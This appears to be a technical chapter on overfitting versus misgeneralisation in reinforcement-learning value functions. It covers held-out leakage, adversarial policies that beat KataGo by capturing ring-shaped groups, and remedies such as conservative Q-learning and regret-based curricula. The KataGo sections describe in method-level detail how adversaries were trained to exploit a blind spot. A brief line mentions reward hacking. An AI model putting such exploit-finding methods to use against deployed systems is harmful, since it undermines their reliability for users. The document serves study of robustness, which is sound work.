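### Leakage between the two sides of a split

Splitting a log carelessly can also hide overfitting. Suppose a researcher holds out 10% of the transitions at random. For a held-out transition in the middle of an episode, there is an 81% chance that both neighbouring transitions are in the training set, and a 99% chance that at least one is. Neighbouring states look alike and their returns share most of their rewards, so the network has usually trained on an example nearly the same as the held-out one. This problem is known as leakage.

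In the corridor, a leaky split can rank a network that has memorised payments above the correct coin function. The coin pays 0 or 20 at random. Suppose the pictures from each episode also have a slightly different background, unrelated to the payment. A network with enough weights could memorise which background went with which payment. If the researcher holds out single pictures, the network can use the background of a held-out picture from cell 9 to predict the return with a squared error of 0. The coin function has an expected squared error of 81 on the same picture. In a new episode the background is new, so the memorised payments don't help, and the network's expected squared error is 162.

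Bootstrapped targets also leak information from the training set into the validation set, because the next state in a held-out transition is usually the starting state of a training transition. The network may therefore already have fitted the value estimate used to compute the held-out target.

Holding out whole episodes prevents both kinds of leakage. Li and colleagues did this by collecting a separate held-out episode after every ten training episodes. Holding out whole episodes also gives a more accurate count of the evidence. If 10,000 held-out transitions come from ten episodes, and the transitions within each episode are nearly copies of one another, Hoeffding's inequality should use n = 10. The margin is then 0.43 instead of 0.014. Van der Laan and colleagues make a smaller correction for data from one long run. They multiply the number of transitions by a factor between 0 and 1,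 which is smaller when the starting state influences later states for longer. With a factor of 0.01, 10,000 transitions count as 100.

The right unit for splitting the data depends on what will be new in deployment, and it can be larger than an episode. In CoinRun, the level was a better unit than the state. Similarly, if several episodes come from the same patient, the researcher should hold them all out together.

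Held-out data can closely match training data without any leakage. In a deterministic game that always starts in the same position, a policy without randomness produces the same episode every time, so the held-out episodes are exact copies of the training ones. The validation score is then a correct estimate of the error on the training distribution, which consists of that one episode. If the policy changes a single move, the game can reach positions that appear in neither the training nor the held-out data.

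## Misjudged positions in superhuman Go programs

Go programs can generate as many training games as their developers can pay for, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain their errors. KataGo plays better than any human but misjudges some positions that amateurs can learn to handle.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

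### A value function trained on self-play

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how KataGo works. Its neural network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates the probability of winning. Before each move, KataGo plays out the suggested moves and uses the value head to judge the resulting positions. The amount of this search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

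KataGo produces its training data by playing against itself, and the value head learns to predict who won each game. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and γ = 1, this is regression on observed returns rather than bootstrapping, and the correct value of a position s is

V(s) = P(win from s)

A network could in principle overfit by training repeatedly on a few games and memorising who won them, since all the positions in a game share one result. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that having only one result per game makes learning to predict the winner slow and noisy. One remedy he describes is to play more games with the same computing power.

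But KataGo keeps training on new games, and these correct a network that has memorised old results. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, and public training was still going on in 2026, according to a KataGo release note. Memorisation would also tend to cause scattered errors in ordinary positions, whereas the errors that Wang and colleagues found occur in one recognisable kind of position.

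### An opponent that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, to beat fixed versions of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and played first against early, weak versions, then against stronger ones. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. They blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware,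 KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary nevertheless loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by reacting early, but it evaluates the ring as safe.

For most of a typical game, KataGo predicts that it will win with over 99% confidence. The prediction often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured these errors with the cross-entropy loss,

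loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69 whoever wins. A prediction of 99% has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong.

Some prediction loss is normal, because nobody can be sure of the result early in an even game. KataGo's loss in self-play games therefore served as the baseline. KataGo predicted the result much less accurately in the games that the adversary won. Its loss was above the baseline for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

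Searching further makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't eliminate the error. The search has to stop somewhere, and KataGo then uses the value head to evaluate the position it has reached. If the capture is still many moves away, that evaluation is likely to be wrong too.

### What goes wrong with circular groups

The value of a position depends on how both players will continue, and KataGo's value head learned from games in which KataGo played both sides. If KataGo, playing as the opponent, would also fail to capture the ring, a prediction of victory could be correct for self-play and wrong only against the adversary.

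This is unlikely to be the main explanation. The adversary is generally much weaker than KataGo, so facing it should make a win more likely. KataGo's training later started some self-play games from positions that already contained rings, and the value head's predictions for many of these positions changed greatly. If the rings had usually survived in those games, the results would have confirmed the old predictions.

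David Wu offered another explanation in an online discussion in 2023. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so each layer passed information between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can go round more than once and include the same liberties again. If a ring of 20 stones has three liberties and the total moves one stone per layer, it goes round three times in 60 layers and reaches nine. A group three moves from capture then appears to be nine moves away.

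Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. Training therefore does little to make the network learn a more complicated method, and the error would barely affect results on held-out self-play games. He found that editing a misjudged position to break the ring consistently corrected the evaluation, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. He also tested three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, on positions with such rings, and all three badly misjudged them. Wu calls the problem misgeneralisation and is more than 70% confident that the main cause is the combination of convolution and scarce data.

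Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on a position that contained a ring with its activity on a position that differed by one stone and had no ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. This suggests that the network responds to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network miscounts liberties.

Self-play occasionally produces ring-shaped groups, so unlimited self-play might eventually correct the value head's misjudgement of them. But even KataGo's very large training run had not corrected it, so "misgeneralisation" is a more useful name for the error than "overfitting", as it was in the corridor example, where the coin moved once in a million episodes.

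### Attempted repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's public training run began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Even without search, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page accompanying the research. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against repaired networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

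In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on more of these positions. They also tested two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

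The other defence was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. The table shows how often adversaries beat the programs by capturing rings. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
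| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
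| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against adversaries that KataGo had already faced, but none withstood new ones. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time. For example, the 27% in December 2023 and the 56% in May 2024 came from different adversaries, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. Some attacks became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

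All the adversaries from the nine rounds captured rings, but varied their size, their position and the arrangement of the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo did not generalise well from one to another. Wu explains in the interview that the outcome depends on a huge number of combinations of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups. Adding examples by hand corrects most of the errors, but the examples will always miss some combinations.

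This makes the nine-round experiment similar to training on a few CoinRun levels. If each adversary counts as one data point, the final KataGo had trained on only nine. It lost only a few per cent of its games against those nine at moderate search settings, but it often lost to new adversaries. It is therefore fair to say that KataGo overfitted to the adversaries, even though it had trained on many games. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough attacks might solve the problem, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

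Training on rings did not remove an unrelated weakness either. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to recapture a stone, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented it. The network made this mistake even though one of its inputs marks the moves this rule forbids.

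### Convolution, self-play or scarce data

The transformer's losses count against part of Wu's explanation, since a transformer doesn't need to pass liberty counts from neighbour to neighbour. The program was also strong, winning two of three games against professionals. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may explore too few kinds of position.

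*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that complicate both conclusions. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two small networks, one purely convolutional and one that also had transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players. Both networks then played Wang and colleagues' adversary from 24 openings that already contained rings, for 720 games in total. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the one with transformer layers.

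The difference suggests that architecture matters somewhat, but the adversary was not retrained against either network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well until the adversary was retrained.

The convolutional network did poorly even though it had learned from human games, so self-play can't be the only cause of the weakness. Contested rings are also rare in human games, and Wu notes that a notable case occurs in top professional play only every few years. Scarce data therefore fits the results better than convolution or self-play alone, although a small network may also have lost some of these games because it was weak in general.

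### Errors that an opponent looks for

One objection is that the attack may reveal little about KataGo's reliability in ordinary use. The adversary was trained specifically to find KataGo's mistakes, and any large network probably has some that such a search would uncover. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although KataGo had been public since 2019.

People can also carry out the attack without help from a program. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. According to *Vision transformer*, another page accompanying the research, Pelrine also beat the transformer program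 with a ring. Other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

The human victories show that KataGo's value head is wrong over a broad and recognisable set of positions. A person following a general plan would have little chance of reaching the errors if they were isolated points, like those in the experiment with the two spheres. Several separately trained programs also share the weakness, which accidents of KataGo's own training sample would not explain.

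The human players had still learned the plan from a program. In the discussion where Wu gave his explanation, one participant compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess opponent. Another thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo, because a program had found the strategy using a great deal of computation. Whoever deserves the credit, an opponent who knows the plan can choose to play it, which changes the deployment distribution for KataGo's value function. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will rarely encounter the error.

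### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and no results from comparable attacks on the 2025 and 2026 networks appear to have been published. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a large enough ring with the right combination of other features can still mislead the network.

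KataGo released a major transformer-based network in the summer of 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. Given Tseng and colleagues' experience with a transformer, the new architecture may still have the weakness.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reports that he avoided fights and secured territory in the deciding game, so the match is not evidence about rings. Still, Shin lost a game even with a two-stone advantage, whereas Pelrine could give a KataGo bot nine stones and win by using the ring. The comparison is rough, because the two opponents were different versions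 of KataGo under different conditions, but an 11-stone difference is enormous in Go.

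## Tests and remedies suited to each failure

KataGo still misjudged ring-shaped groups after years of training on new self-play games, the usual remedy for overfitting. Adding positions that contained rings helped much more but did not fully fix the problem. A developer who confuses overfitting with misgeneralisation can use a lot of compute on the wrong remedy.

### Choosing a regulariser by held-out error

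Overfitting has two standard remedies. Training on more episodes of the same kind averages out chance patterns in the sample, and regularisation makes those patterns harder to fit. For example, weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero, and dropout switches off random units during training. Error on held-out episodes shows whether the remedy has worked.

Li and colleagues found that no single regulariser worked well on all their simulated robot tasks. Dropout with normalisation suited some tasks and weight decay suited others. They therefore trained five agents side by side on one shared replay buffer, each with different regularisation. At each step, the agent with the lowest TD error on held-out episodes chose the action.

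Seven methods were ranked by return over the first 300,000 steps of 13 tasks, with 1 as the best rank. Switching between agents had an average rank of 3.15, compared with 3.60 for the best single regulariser, and closed 30% of the gap between weight decay alone and the best choice for each task in hindsight. Switching by the excess Q-value of the policy's actions did worst, with an average rank of 4.96. On fish-swim, switching by training TD error favoured the agent with no regularisation and lowered performance. The method's main drawback is the computing needed to train every candidate.

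Holding out data also leaves the agent with less to learn from. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, measured the effect by sending a random share of an agent's transitions to a validation buffer that the actor and critic never trained on. On four tasks, agents that held out up to an eighth of their data eventually caught up with an agent that trained on all of it, but agents that held out half did not. The loss mattered most in runs of fewer than 250,000 steps. A small buffer does little harm because successive transitions are so similar, but for the same reason it should hold whole episodes rather than single transitions.

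### Pessimism about untried actions

In the five-cell column, an inflated estimate for one untried move spread to earlier cells. Conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed log, counters this by adding a penalty to the usual squared TD error. It minimises

α( E[Q(s, a⁺)] − E[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E[ (TD error)² ]

Here a is the logged action and a⁺ is an action to which the function currently gives a high value. The penalty lowers the estimates for such actions and raises those for logged ones, and α sets its strength. If the values are stored in a table, each update subtracts

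α( μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 )

from the target, where μ is the probability that the method picks the action for lowering and π_β is the action's share of the log in that state. Suppose α is 0.1 and the method always picks the same action. The target falls by 0.1 if that action makes up half the log and by 0.9 if it makes up a tenth. For an untried action the penalty has no limit, so the estimate of 3 in the column would fall until the move no longer looked best.

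If α is too large, the logged actions look best everywhere and the policy copies the log. An offline agent can't test its policy to check for this, so Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed warning signs that require no new episodes. If the average Q-value of the logged actions rises and then falls during training, they diagnose overfitting and use the version of the policy saved at the peak. If the average doesn't fall but the TD error or the penalty term stays large, they try a network with more capacity. If this lowers the error, the original network was underfitting.

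"A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning" reports tests on real robots. In one, a robot learned from 200 logged episodes to pick up an object and place it in a tray, and its average Q-value rose and then fell during training. The version saved just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, while three later versions succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. Adding a regulariser that limits how much information about the state the network can use stopped the fall, and versions saved at the same three later points succeeded in 8, 7 and 7 trials.

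Another robot was trained to put a lid on a pot and to open a drawer, with only 100 episodes per task. The Q-values did not fall and the TD error was large, which suggested underfitting despite the small dataset. The original policy failed all 12 trials of each task. A larger policy network succeeded in 9 lid trials and 8 drawer trials, so more regularisation would probably have been a mistake.

The improvement from 0 to 8 or 9 successes is convincing, but the difference between 7 and 4 successes in nine trials could easily be chance. Kumar and colleagues define overfitting as a low training loss with a poor real return, which would include misgeneralisation. In simulation, the rise and fall was clearest with 50 or 100 episodes, the smallest amounts tried, so a shortage of data was probably part of the cause. Kumar and colleagues describe their guidelines as heuristic, and a value of α that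 is too large can produce the same pattern.

Pessimism can also come from disagreement between critics. Several critics, trained from different random weights, each estimate the value, and the agent uses

average estimate − β × standard deviation

With two critics and β = 1, this is the lower of the two estimates. Nauman and colleagues show that this correction helps only when the average is too high, and makes the error worse when the average is already too low. In their tests, a pessimistic agent did better on a simulated humanoid and an optimistic one on a hopping robot.

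They therefore adjusted β during training to reduce the TD error on the validation buffer. Over 20 tasks, this raised performance by 48% with two updates per step and by 27% with 16. The adjustment assumes that the critics' average estimate for a recorded action is correct, which would be false if all the critics shared an error.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar idea to rewards by training a policy against a set of plausible reward functions instead of one.

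### Reweighting the validation set

If a developer knows how deployment will differ from training, ordinary held-out data can sometimes still measure the deployment error. Let p(s) and q(s) be the probabilities of a state in training and in deployment. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) gives the standard identity, which in the notation used here is

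E_Q[ (G − V(s))² ] = E_P[ w(s) × (G − V(s))² ], where w(s) = q(s) / p(s)

Importance-weighted validation weights each validation error by how common its state is in deployment relative to the validation data. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) used such weights to choose between models in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*.

Suppose the coin in the corridor is in cell 3 in 1% of validation cases and 50% of deployment cases, and at the wall in the rest. Each validation case with the coin in cell 3 has a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The wall function's excess squared error is 13.6 in these cases and 0 in the others. Its unweighted average over the validation cases is 0.136, which is easy to overlook. The weighted average is 0.01 × 50 × 13.6 = 6.8, the same as the average in deployment.

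With 100 validation cases, however, there is a 37% chance that none has the coin in cell 3, in which case the estimate is 0. There is a 26% chance of two or more such cases, which makes the estimate at least twice the true figure. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) examines how this kind of lopsided error affects the choice of model. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance may rise sharply as the number of input features grows, which is a serious problem for images.

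One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a weight of 50 becomes about 7, so a single heavily weighted case counts for less, but the estimate no longer fully corrects for the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on unknown features of the problem, including how severe the shift is.

If the validation data never have the coin in cell 3, then p(s) is 0 and the weight is undefined. The remaining cases all have an excess error of 0, so any weighting of them gives 0, while the true excess error in deployment is still 6.8. Amortila and colleagues' regression method needs no weights, but its guarantee also fails here.

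For value functions, the identity also assumes that a given state leads to the same returns in training and deployment. Returns depend on the policy, so if the deployed policy differs from the one that produced the held-out returns, weighting the states won't correct for the difference in returns.

### Separating the proxy from the goal

When training never separates a proxy from the goal, a test has to do so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested maze agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, changing only the position of the cheese. If an agent failed on only some of these levels, the cheese's position had to be the cause. Brown and Young found that training on one feature sometimes changed how much their agents valued another. A test that compared the goal with only one suspected proxy could therefore miss part of what an agent had learned.

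Developers can also hold out whole environments, which doesn't require them to suspect a particular proxy. They might train on nine games and test on a tenth, or train on generated mazes and test on mazes drawn by hand. This can reveal a proxy that nobody had thought of, but only if the held-out environments happen to separate the proxy from the intended goal. New CoinRun levels from the original generator would not do this, because the coin is always at the far right.

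In the new environments, the developer can compare the values predicted at the start of each episode with the returns that follow. With the coin in cell 3 and the agent in cell 4, the wall function predicts 5.31 and the agent's return is 0. Smaller errors take more episodes to detect. An agent next to the coin gets a return of 0 or 18, so the developer needs 324 episodes to bring the standard error of the average return down to 0.5.

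A critic's predictions can also match the returns even when the agent fails. If the critic keeps training while its actor always walks past the coin, it may correctly learn to predict a return of 0.

Measuring disagreement among independently trained critics requires no returns. If some critics have learned the coin function and others the wall function, they agree in every training situation but give different values, 9 and 5.31 respectively, once the coin moves. Disagreement on new episodes from the training distribution points to overfitting instead, especially if each critic trained on different episodes. But critics with the same inductive bias may all learn the wall function and agree on the wrong value. Similarly, several separately trained Go programs misjudged the same rings.

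Attribution maps, such as the pixel maps of the CoinRun critic, would suggest that the critic had learned a proxy if they highlighted the wall and ignored the coin. In CoinRun, both stood out. These maps typically measure how small changes to a picture affect the critic's estimate, and moving an object may have a different effect. A more direct test is to redraw the picture with the coin in cell 3 and run the critic again. For an agent in cell 4, the coin function's estimate rises from 5.31 to 9, while the wall function's stays at 5.31.

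To build most of these tests, developers must already suspect the shift they are testing for. They would move the coin only after wondering whether its position matters. Importance weights require an estimate of what deployment will look like, and even Brown and Young's 276 pairs could reveal only preferences about colour and shape. Automatically searching for situations where the agent fails, as in the attacks on KataGo, reduces this problem, but the search still needs a simulator that can produce the failure and a reward that is correct when it occurs.

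### Broader training and levels chosen by regret

The main remedy for misgeneralisation is training data in which the proxy and the goal require different behaviour. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels helped a lot. The simplest method is to vary the levels at random, but random variation may rarely produce levels that separate the proxy from the goal. The order of training can also matter. When Brown and Young's agents trained on one goal and then on another that shared its colour or shape, they put much less value on the new feature than they would have without the overlap. Corrective examples may therefore have less effect if they are added late than if they are included from the start.

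Another approach is to choose levels by regret, defined here as the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that follows the wall function has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the wall, and 9 when the coin is in cell 3 and the agent is in cell 4. If the second level makes up 1% of training, it lowers the average return by only 0.09, but a program that selects for high regret will choose it repeatedly.

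Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training with this approach ends with a worst-case regret within ε of the smallest possible, the agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels were at the start. They assume that the agent can see everything relevant about the level and that the program always finds the levels with the highest regret.

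In practice, programs keep a buffer of levels with high estimated regret and replay them. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes an extension that also alters these levels, such as by moving an object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both versions with random levels in three grid worlds. In the game with cheese in a corner, ordinary training misgeneralised when 1% of levels were distinguishing, but all the regret-based methods learned the right goal. When given the exact best return for each level, the version that altered levels succeeded in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

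The best possible return is rarely known, so a common substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In the game with keys and chests, the altering version did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. In the corridor, the estimate can make regret too high or too low. An agent that is next to the coin and behaves perfectly gets 18 half the time and 9 on average, so its estimated regret is 9, although its true regret is 0. If an agent always walks away from a coin in cell 3, it has never earned anything there, and its true regret of 9 is estimated as 0.

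Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, estimate regret from the critic instead. They measure how far the critic's estimate falls from its highest point during an episode, after allowing for discounting and rewards. A large fall suggests that the agent missed something better. In mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the way, choosing levels to replay by this measure worked much better than using two older estimates, both of which did extremely poorly. Generating each maze as the agent explored it worked better still, especially in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

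These tests measured whether agents could solve unfamiliar mazes, not whether they pursued the right goal. The method also depends on the critic, which can give an unsolvable level a high score by overestimating its value. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved. In the corridor, this rule would discard the level with the coin in cell 3, because an agent that follows the wall function never solves it.

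*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This measure has the same problem. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when the agent always fails. If random moves occasionally reached the coin, the level would have a positive score under either rule.

Selecting levels by regret can stall learning even when the regret is exact. Some levels have regret that no policy can remove, for example because the agent can't see what it needs to know. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that the program may keep selecting those levels while the agent could still improve on others. With their modified method, the agent continues to learn in such cases.

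Choosing levels by regret reduces the circularity because nobody has to name the proxy, but someone still has to decide what can vary. When training began with no distinguishing levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method could succeed only if its alterations could create them. The reward must also be correct on the new levels, which is easy to ensure when the reward is for a coin and harder when it is based on human judgement.

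### When a remedy favours the wrong function

Regularisation can favour a proxy. Suppose a regulariser adds a fixed penalty for each movable object a value function takes into account, and the coin function uses one more such object than the wall function. If the coin never moves in training, any penalty favours the wall function. If the coin is in cell 3 in 1% of training cases, the wall function's average error is 0.136 higher than the coin function's. A penalty of 0.1 per object then still favours the coin function, but a penalty of 0.2 favours the wall function. Real regularisers don't count objects, so their effect depends on which function the network can represent more simply.

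Pessimism can have a similar effect. Suppose one critic has learned the coin function, another the wall function, and the coin is in cell 3.

| Agent's cell | Coin critic | Wall critic | Average | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4.78 | 7.39 | 4.78 |
| 4 | 9 | 5.31 | 7.16 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.90 | 7.00 | 5.90 |

From cell 4, an agent that uses the average estimate moves to cell 3 and gets the coin, while an agent that uses the lower estimate moves to cell 5, away from the coin. A validation buffer can't help choose β here, because the critics agree on the training distribution and β has no effect there.

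Broader training can in turn increase overfitting. Suppose a table stores a separate value for each combination of agent and coin positions, and is trained on 100 runs that start one cell from the coin. The variance of the return is 81, so the generalisation gap is 2 × 81 / 100 = 1.62. If the 100 runs are instead split equally among ten coin positions, each entry has ten runs and the gap is 16.2. For a network that shares what it learns across positions, the gap would grow less, but the network may still need more data in total.

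The table below matches common symptoms to tests and remedies. The last row describes underfitting, which a developer who checks only the agent's return can mistake for overfitting or misgeneralisation.

| Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error is low on training episodes and higher on new ones from the same source | Hold out whole episodes | More episodes of the same kind, or regularisation chosen by held-out error |
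| More updates per transition make the agent worse | Compare held-out TD error among agents that share a replay buffer | Let the agent with the lowest held-out TD error act |
| In conservative offline learning, the average Q-value of logged actions rises and then falls | Check that the training loss is low, and repeat with a smaller α | Use the version saved at the peak, regularise, or reduce α |
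| Rare or untried actions have very high estimates | Compare critics with one another, or try the actions where this is safe | Pessimistic estimates, or new data on those actions |
| The agent does well on new episodes but pursues the wrong thing when conditions change | Separate the suspected proxy from the goal, or hold out whole environments | Training levels that separate them, placed by hand or chosen by regret |
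| Error is high even on the training data | See whether a larger network lowers it | More capacity |
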